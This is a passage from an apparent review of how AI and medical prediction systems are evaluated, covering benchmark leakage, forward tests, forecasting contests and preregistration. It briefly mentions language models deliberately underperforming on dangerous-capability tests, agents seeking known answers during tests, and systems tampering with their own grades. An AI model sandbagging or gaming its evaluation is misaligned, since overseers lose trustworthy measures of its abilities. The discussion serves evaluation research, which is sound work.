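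One way around this problem is to appraise a specific claim about the model instead of the model in general. For example, a company that wants an agent to fix bugs in its own payroll software has an intended use, a population of bugs and a prediction moment, so it can assess how closely SWE-bench resembles its own work. The same score may be good evidence for one buyer and poor evidence for another, so a general model can't have a single rating.

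Undisclosed training data are a harder problem. The makers of a sepsis model can list the patients whose data they used, but according to *PREP-Eval*, recent documents from the largest AI developers give very limited information on whether test data overlap with training data. If assessors answer question 4.5 honestly, they will put "no information" for nearly every public benchmark, and the question will no longer separate good tests from bad ones.

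Question 4.7 lists calibration and discrimination (how well a model ranks cases) as measures of performance. Both need a probability or a score for each case. A code patch or a letter to a patient doesn't come with either unless the testers also ask the system how confident it is.

A sepsis model is also fixed, while a language model's score depends on how testers run it. One factor is the *scaffold*, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Dan and colleagues ran three models with three scaffolds each. Inkling's score ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% depending on the scaffold, but the other models' scores varied by less than two points. Scores also depend on the effort setting. In Jain's restricted test, Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% at low effort and 82.0% at maximum. When Epoch AI improved its tools, test machines and limits on text length in February 2026,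 scores on the same problems rose significantly. The prompt can even change the size of a leak, since Jain's agents tried to find known answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines tests of whether a model is dangerous. A low score on these tests is reassuring, but it may be misleading because the testers did not find the right prompt or tools, or because the model deliberately did badly. PROBAST+AI allows for bias in both directions, but blood tests and regression equations cannot deliberately underperform, as a language model might.

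### Questions to add

Questions 2.3 and 2.4 catch the leaks that AI tests share with hospital records, namely text written with hindsight and files from after the prediction moment. The medical questions are weak on memory, on inputs that an agent finds for itself and on tampering with the score. A supplement for AI tests could ask:

- **Reach.** What could the system open, search or download during the test, and did anybody read the runs to see what it used?
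- **Memory.** Are the problems newer than the model or private? If neither, did the testers look for signs that it had seen the solutions?
- **Scoring.** Could the system see or change anything that affects its grade, and did the testers grade its work on a clean machine?
- **Graders.** What did the graders know about the source of each answer, and how often did they agree?
- **Set-up.** Which version, prompt, tools and budget did the testers use, and did they choose them by trying variants on the test problems?
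- **Effort.** If the score is low, what did the testers do to get the system's best work?

A reader can answer few of these questions from a published score. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers who use an evaluation as evidence that a model is safe should have to list and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts should review the justifications. The same rule would suit claims about what a model can do. The review would also need a date, because a benchmark that was safe with Opus 4.6 leaked 14 points with Opus 4.8.

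## What happens when AI systems are tested forward in time?

A forward test shuts out most of the leaks described so far. If a system scores lower on it than on the retrospective test, the natural suspicion is that the old test leaked. But a fall does not prove a leak, because a forward test usually changes several things at once. At least four causes can lower the score, and a different comparison isolates each of them:

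| Cause | What goes wrong | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The old test gave the system information about the outcome | Remove the suspect information and repeat the old test |
| Changed cases | The new cases differ from the old ones | Compare old and new cases using the same source of data |
| Changed data feeds | The same facts arrive late, incomplete or in another format | Compare two sources of data on the same cases |
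| Human use | People give the system poor inputs or don't act on good outputs | Compare the system alone with people using it, on the same cases |

### An infection model on old and live data

The Michigan bowel-infection study by Ötles and colleagues separates changed cases from changed data feeds. The team trained its daily risk model on 175,934 stays from 2013 to 2017 and set the threshold for an alert using scores from 2018–19. The model then ran in silent mode from July 2020 to June 2021. Besides the two scores for that period, the team reports one for the previous year's patients:

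| | 2019–20 patients, research database | 2020–21 patients, research database | 2020–21 patients, live feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The AUROC rose by 0.005 from one year to the next when the data came from the same database, and fell by 0.016 when data for the same patients came from the live feed instead. The net fall of 0.011 could be due entirely to chance, since each year had fewer than 200 infections and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.056 to a rise of 0.033.

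The live test began in July 2020, during the pandemic. The middle column is evidence against the pandemic as the cause of the difference between the first and last columns, at least for the model's ability to rank patients.

The Brier score got worse mainly because of the change of year, but it is a poor guide here. Fewer than 1% of the patients caught the infection, so forecasting zero risk for everybody would have scored about 0.007. The model's score of 0.163 means that its estimates were typically off by about 0.4. They can rank patients by risk, but they are too inaccurate to use as probabilities.

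At the preset threshold, precision fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so a nurse would have had to check about 38 patients to find one infection, up from 28.

The two data sources differ mainly in speed and tidiness. Records reach the research database a day to a week after staff enter them, while the live feed had to deliver them within eight hours. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, but only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. To find out which differences affected the model's performance, the team replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the database version. Replacing the patients' medication history raised the AUROC for the first half of the live period from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other group added more than 0.005. The live system had to piece together the last 90 days of medication history from two sets of tables.

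The live feed also broke down at times. The model failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and most of the stays whose scores differed greatly between the two sources included many of those days. A retrospective test can't reveal this kind of failure, because it uses data that has already been downloaded.

Part of the 0.016 may be leakage after all. Staff sometimes record a patient's vital signs late and backdate them, so the research database shows those readings as available before anyone had entered them into a computer. If the model used such a reading, it had information it could not have had in live use, though not necessarily information about the infection.

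The retrospective score therefore held up fairly well, as it did for the San Diego sepsis program. A changed data feed can lower performance much more, as it did for the kidney model, which fell to the level of chance because of a file format.

### AI in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is a clearer success. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to either standard screening or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

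The protocol set the rate of *interval cancers* as the main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The protocol also specified that the AI would count as no worse than standard reading only if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so the AI met the standard. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval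 cancers.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other, and a 44% drop in radiologists' reading workload. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

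The 80.5% could overstate the benefit, because screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm. Finding more of them raises the share of cancers found at screening without helping anyone. The expert panel thinks this did not happen, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since some small invasive tumours also grow very slowly. The interval cancer rate avoids the problem because it counts cancers that appeared after screening had missed them.

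In the MASAI trial, there were 12% fewer interval cancers with the AI software, though the true effect could lie anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. Retrospective tests of the same software could easily have led readers to expect a larger reduction. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of interval cancers, which might suggest that the software could prevent nearly half of interval cancers.

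The difference between the 45.0% and the 12% could arise without a leak. A top score in MASAI sent the mammogram to two radiologists, which is what every mammogram gets in standard screening. A radiologist still had to see the tumour and call the woman back. The 12% reflects the outcome of those decisions, whereas the 45.0% measures only what the software flagged.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had an interval cancer. They checked whether the system had marked the right place as well as given a high score. The study could not measure false alarms, because all the women in it had cancer. The two radiologists who judged whether each tumour had been visible presumably also knew there was a tumour to find.

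The trial took so long that the software had a newer version by the time the final results appeared. The newer version gave its top score to more of the screen-detected cancers (93.5%) than the older version did, but to no more of the interval cancers. Strictly, the trial's results apply only to the older version.

### Medical advice for the public

In MASAI, the people using the AI were radiologists. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested users with no training. In this preregistered study, 1,298 UK adults each read a scenario, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and acted as if it were happening at home. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms.

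Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The team then randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Control participants could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The team collected 600 responses in each group.

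Given the full scenarios, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was no worse at choosing an action and better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. If about a third of the participants using models named a relevant condition, the control group's rate would be somewhat under half.

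In the transcripts of conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. So roughly 25 percentage points were lost because the models got less information or used it worse. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those 16.

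Performance fell by more than 30 further points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestion.

These counts somewhat overstate the fall, because participants listed fewer conditions than the models suggested, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one. On that measure the fall was still substantial, from 56.3% to under 44.2%.

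Leakage can't easily explain the gap, since the scenarios were new and the models did well on them when working alone. The drop comes from the conversations between users and models, including what the models said. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem in advance. They collected medical exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios and compared each model's exam score with its users' results on that topic. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, but it was largely unrelated to how well the users did. When language models played the patients instead, they got better results than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted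 which scenarios people would find hard.

The study is limited as a forward test because its participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache can notice and report things that no scenario mentions. The three models also date from 2024, and a newer model may ask better questions.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models also beat experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, which has raised concern that they could help beginners do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models' knowledge helps people do hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google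 DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

The team preregistered the trial and its main outcome, the completion of three core tasks. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in, and the team registered its statistical plan before learning the group assignments. It counted participants who dropped out as not having completed the tasks.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

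The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). A team with no registered plan could have presented that last comparison as its main result. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because Hong and colleagues compared four tasks in two sets of participants, and any of those eight comparisons could have produced a low p-value by chance. Attendance could also have depended on how well the work was going.

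In an analysis it labels post hoc, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked than the comparison group did. These 21 results are not independent, because a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit that the study could not detect in its main outcome because that outcome was too rare.

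The models' strong test scores might not have carried over for several reasons. Written questions don't test manual skill, so they differed from the tasks participants had to do. The models also made mistakes that the participants could not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

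The results apply to the models of mid-2025 and to beginners with only a short training session in using them.

### Experienced programmers

Experts have shown the same mistaken confidence. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

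METR (2025) noted that it had recently published research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people one to two hours. That result is compatible with AI slowing developers down, because the two findings concern different capability claims. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes 35. If the AI's code is usable half the time, she spends 35 minutes on every task and another 60 on half of them. She averages 65 minutes per task, so the AI slows her down even though it can do half her tasks.

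The benchmark tasks also differed from those in the trial, where the developers already knew their projects well. The contrast could therefore come from the different tasks, from people using the AI, or from both, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports its data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished 18% faster with AI (95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits finished 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

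METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, probably the ones on which AI saves the most time. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any single task took.

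The first trial may have had a milder form of this bias. One participant says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended tasks, where they thought AI might have helped more.

Asking developers directly would avoid the selection of tasks, but their answers may be far off. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. In March 2025, however, METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about the value of work, not speed. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

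METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, though the second trial is only very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is not a measure of how AI affects programmers now.

### Live forecasting tournaments

In a live forecasting tournament, nobody has to act on the system's answer, so how people use it can't lower the score. By late 2026, the best AI systems were doing about as well as top human forecasters in these tournaments.

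Metaculus compares AI systems, or bots, with ten strong human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It used the questions the Pros did not answer to pick the ten best bots. This matters because the ten best bots on the shared questions would have been partly lucky. Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into one team forecast.

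The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros. Zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026) published the latest figure on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
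| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly closed the gap. The spring score was near zero, but its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better.

A team of ten bots is also stronger than any one of them. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. In summer, only four Pros did. Adding weak bots makes a team worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. A company that buys one forecasting system should therefore look at that system's own record.

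ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

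Cassi's system also ranked above the typical superforecaster on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. An earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected from past progress that AI would match superforecasters on data questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August, but AI did so in May and July respectively.

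The human data in this comparison are much weaker than the AI data. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and the latest systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts each score for how hard the questions were, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The AI forecasts are prospective, but the claim of parity also depends on the statistical model behind the adjustment. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

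Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds several objections, though Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and they rarely updated their forecasts. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely from data. Some models may also just copy market prices. In an earlier analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

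A market price, like a doctor's order for a blood culture, is a legitimate input that reflects other people's work. But a system that repeats the price adds little for users who can already see it, and its score isn't a reliable guide to how it will do on questions that no market covers.

Good Judgment also cites Metaculus, where it says Pros have led "by a large margin" in every competition. The newer results in the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2 September 2026), no longer support this. The Metaculus tournament avoids the main objection to ForecastBench, because its Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same months.

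Results were similar in a third contest, the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in late August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but wrote a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters.

All these contests favour questions that have a clear answer within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on such questions, and argues that researchers need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast might estimate how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are hard to test live, because if the Democrats lose, nobody can observe what would have happened had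 they won.

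## What would a prospective, preregistered AI evaluation require?

The organisers of a live forecasting tournament settle the questions and the scoring before anyone knows the answers. A company that tests its own product has to create these conditions itself, and *preregistration* lets outsiders check that it did. Before anyone can know the results, the investigators file a dated plan that they cannot alter, and readers later compare the report with the plan.

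Suppose a company sells lawyers a program that forecasts the decisions of an appeal court. The court decides 60 cases a year and reverses the lower court in about 70% of them. A preregistered test of the program could go like this:

1. State the claim, the user and the prediction moment. For example, "On the day after oral argument, the program tells a lawyer in the case whether the court will reverse, and it is right 80% of the time."
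2. Fix the system. The plan gives the exact version of the model, the full text of the prompts, the tools the program may use, and how much text, time and how many attempts it may spend on each case.
3. Save the inputs. On the day after argument, the team stores a dated copy of the written arguments, the transcript and every web page the program opens.
4. Name the baseline, the measure and the passing mark. The baseline here is to predict a reversal every time, the measure is the share of cases forecast correctly, and the passing mark depends on the number of cases.
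5. Lodge the plan with an outside register before the first forecast. Lodge each forecast, sealed, before the court rules.
6. Wait for the rulings.
7. Grade blind. Somebody who has not seen the forecasts records what the court decided.
8. Report every run, including failed ones, and explain every departure from the plan.

The plan also has to cover cases that lack a clear outcome or a forecast. The court may reverse on one point and affirm on another, or dismiss a case without deciding it. The program may crash or refuse to answer. A team that decides how to score these cases after the rulings can drop cases the program got wrong, perhaps without meaning to. A safe rule is to count a missing forecast as an error and to exclude a case only if the court never decides it.

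The team can seal a forecast by publishing its *hash*, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. But if the forecast has only two possible answers, an outsider could compute the hash of each and see which matches, so the team should add random characters to the file before computing the hash.

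### How many cases are enough?

The number depends on how small a difference the test has to detect. Suppose the program's true accuracy is 80% and the baseline's is 70%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% *power*. It also accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The usual formula for comparing an accuracy with a fixed value is:

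n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the baseline (0.7) and p₁ is the program's accuracy (0.8). 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and 80% power. The two square roots are 0.458 and 0.4, so the numerator is (0.898 + 0.337)², or 1.525. Dividing by 0.1² gives 152.5, so the team needs 153 cases, about two and a half years of the court's work. To pass, the program must get at least 119 of them right, or 78%.

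A team that stopped after one year would need 50 correct forecasts out of 60 to pass. A program with a true accuracy of 80% would have about a one in three chance of passing. Smaller advantages take far longer to establish, and distinguishing 75% accuracy from 70% takes 638 cases, which is more than ten years' worth.

The formula treats 70% as exact and permanent, but the share of reversals changes from year to year. A fairer test scores the program and the rule on the same cases. As with Stiglitz's model, the two differ only when the program predicts that the court will affirm. If the program does so in 20% of cases and is right in three quarters of those, it scores ten percentage points higher than the rule, and the team needs about 155 cases. If it does so in 30% of cases and is right in two thirds of those, the lead is the same, but the team needs about 233 cases.

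The team should also specify in the plan when the test ends. If they check the result after each of three years and stop as soon as it looks significant, the risk of a false finding rises from 5% to about 11%.

Tests with many cases can also be too small to show which of two models is better. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

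### A working example from biology

Structural biologists have run CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, as a prospective contest every two years since 1994. It tests methods that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories that have determined a structure, or are about to, tell the organisers and withhold the result. The organisers release the sequence and set a deadline, typically about three days for automatic programs and three weeks for human teams. If the structure becomes public before the deadline, they cancel the target. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures, knowing each team only by a number.

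The main measure uses four distances, from 1 to 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). It averages the shares of amino acids that the prediction places within each distance of their true position. A team may submit five structures for a target, but it has to name one as its first choice. The main ranking uses that one, so submitting more guesses does not improve a team's place in it.

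In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far above anything in earlier rounds. The journal Science reported that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. One target helped to settle the matter, a protein from a single-celled organism whose structure a German laboratory had tried to determine for ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have leaked, yet AlphaFold's prediction allowed the laboratory to make sense of its own X-ray data.

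For most CASP targets, somebody already has the answer or soon will, and the contest relies on laboratories to keep it secret. Using such targets lets the contest finish in months rather than years. AI evaluators could look for similar material, such as experiments that scientists have finished but not published.

CASP has two limits as a model for testing a product. Its proteins come from whatever laboratories happened to be studying, so they are not a representative sample. Human teams can also change their methods between targets, so their scores measure the team more than any fixed program. The scores of the automatic programs better support a capability claim.

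### Proposals for AI evaluations

Several groups have proposed ways to bring preregistration to AI. An early proposal, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023), covers predictive models that researchers train themselves. It responds to the risk that researchers will make choices after seeing the data or accidentally reuse a test set. The paper offers a short template and reports a qualitative study with machine-learning researchers, but the study could not measure how much bias the template removes.

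Three proposals deal with language models. *PREP-Eval* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) applies to any AI evaluation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies that treat AI agents like participants in a psychology experiment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses research in which a language model labels the data.

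| Proposal | When do trial runs happen? | What must the team report? |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | After registration | A final report that explains every deviation |
| Vaccaro | Before registration, with the number of attempts disclosed | Results for every model, prompt and setting in the plan |
| Thomas and colleagues | Before registration, on existing models | The result on the first eligible model released afterwards |

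The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the European Union and Japan. The document's glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as agreeing on the experiments and on drafts of the reports before the evaluators start work with the model. However, the steps in the guidance don't include filing a plan with anyone, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still leave outsiders with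 nothing to compare the report with.

*PREP-Eval* sets out the most complete procedure of these. Its six phases are goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. The team registers at the end of the third phase and adds its final report at the end of the sixth. The register may be public or private, and the team can leave out sensitive details. Carro and colleagues apply the procedure to five studies that other researchers had already published and one hypothetical example. These examples show that evaluators can fill in the forms, but not whether doing so would have changed any result.

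Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is poorly suited to some work, including evaluations on very short deadlines, pure exploration and routine tests with settled methods. It is also poorly suited to studies of how much AI helps people, such as the trials with programmers and laboratory novices, but these studies can follow the established rules for experiments on people.

### Choices that can change the result

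Vaccaro lists about 30 choices that a researcher can adjust until an experiment with an AI agent gives the desired result. They include the model, its version, the wording and order of the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals, and the rule for scoring answers. Trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies, and the published paper usually mentions only the last combination tried.

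To show how much the choice of test design can affect results, Vaccaro tested language models for *anchoring*, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, covering every combination of nine models, three general instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could have picked versions to support almost any conclusion.

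The range is probably wider than in most real studies, because each version used a single question. Researchers normally average over several, which evens out some of the differences. But capability scores also vary with how the test is run. In Jain's coding tests, for example, changing one model's effort setting moved its score by almost eight points.

Vaccaro's template would have researchers write down:

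- the exact version of the model ("gpt-4-0125-preview", for instance, where many papers would put "GPT-4")
- every prompt, word for word
- the limits on text, time and retries
- the main measure, the statistical test and the rule for reading the result
- what happens to refused or garbled answers
- the version and instructions of any model that grades the answers

A preregistered plan can include conditional steps. For example, the team may switch to harder questions if accuracy in a trial run exceeds 90%, provided it wrote down both the rule and the harder questions in advance. Researchers who want to show that a finding holds across models must list the models beforehand and report results for all of them. Vaccaro points out that results from three planned models are much stronger evidence than results from the three that "worked" out of six.

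The economist John Horton and colleagues doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone who distrusts the result can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make the problem worse, because researchers can search through more versions. Published code lets others repeat the final version, but it doesn't reveal the ones researchers tried and dropped. Readers could try alternatives themselves, though few have the time. Vaccaro has the better argument, and the objection doesn't apply to forecasts, since a court, for example, decides each case only once.

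### Trial runs before the plan

Almost every evaluation needs trial runs, if only to check that the software works. They become a problem when the trial cases are also the test cases. A team can run the whole benchmark, keep the prompt that scored best, register that prompt and rerun the benchmark already knowing roughly what the score will be.

Vaccaro deals with this by having researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis, and confirm that they have not begun to collect data. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie about all of this, but signing a false statement is riskier than saying nothing.

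Carro and colleagues place trial runs after registration and let the team change its plan in response, as long as it documents the changes. This makes the trial runs visible. But if the team ran them on test cases, it chose the new plan after seeing some of the results. Registering again after the trial runs and treating the second plan as binding would be safer.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators explore with two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the rest, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. It describes tuning on the final test cases as one of the most common and serious mistakes in this work. Separating the cases this way requires a larger benchmark. If the final score needs 153 cases, the benchmark needs between 510 and 765 in total.

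In a prospective test, the company with the court program can tune it on as many old cases as it likes, because the program will be scored on cases that have not been decided yet. If tuning makes the program fit the old cases too closely, its score on the new ones will be lower. Registration alone proves much less for a benchmark with existing answers, because the plan's date shows when the team filed it but not what the team had already run.

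### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues test a model that has not been released when they register the study, so nobody can tune a prompt on it beforehand, except presumably the company building it. The researchers finalize their prompts and analysis on current models, register both along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the analysis on the first qualifying model to be released. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can limit price or require a minimum benchmark score, and it should cover the case where a company launches a new family of models.

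They tried the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so the true share was assumed to be zero. A set-up counted as producing a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. In the other task, models compared two consecutive days of 100 people's food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, and a set-up counted as producing a false result if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

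The team ran 11 set-ups, with different prompts and settings, on 20 models from four companies. Set-ups that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. The team registered its study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven set-ups that had given false results on the previous model, six did not give one on Grok.

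In the published diary results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and set-up (24%) gave a false result. Among set-ups that had just given a false result, 27% gave another on the next model. Choosing a set-up because it "worked" on the current model was therefore hardly better than choosing one at random, as the method is meant to ensure. The choice helped more for the reviews, where 26% of such set-ups gave a false result again, compared with 12% overall.

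Many of the false results on the diaries may also have been luck. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in 31% of attempts. Thomas and colleagues note that a statistically significant result would need 59%. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, and neither reached it again on the next model. The method thus looks effective, but the study tested it on few serious cases.

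The method did not make real effects harder to find. When the team altered the diary sample so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a second run of the same model. The delay is also short, since someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model.

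The method has a narrower use for capability claims. It can test a claim about a technique, such as "this prompt and these tools let leading models find errors in contracts", but not a claim about a particular model, because the result would come from a different one. It also doesn't prevent memorisation of outcomes and may make it worse, since a newer model has usually read more recent text. If a team registered a back-test on the court's 2025 decisions and ran it on a model trained in 2026, the test would be contaminated even though the analysis was fixed in advance, because the model could have trained on those decisions.

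### Ways around a registered plan

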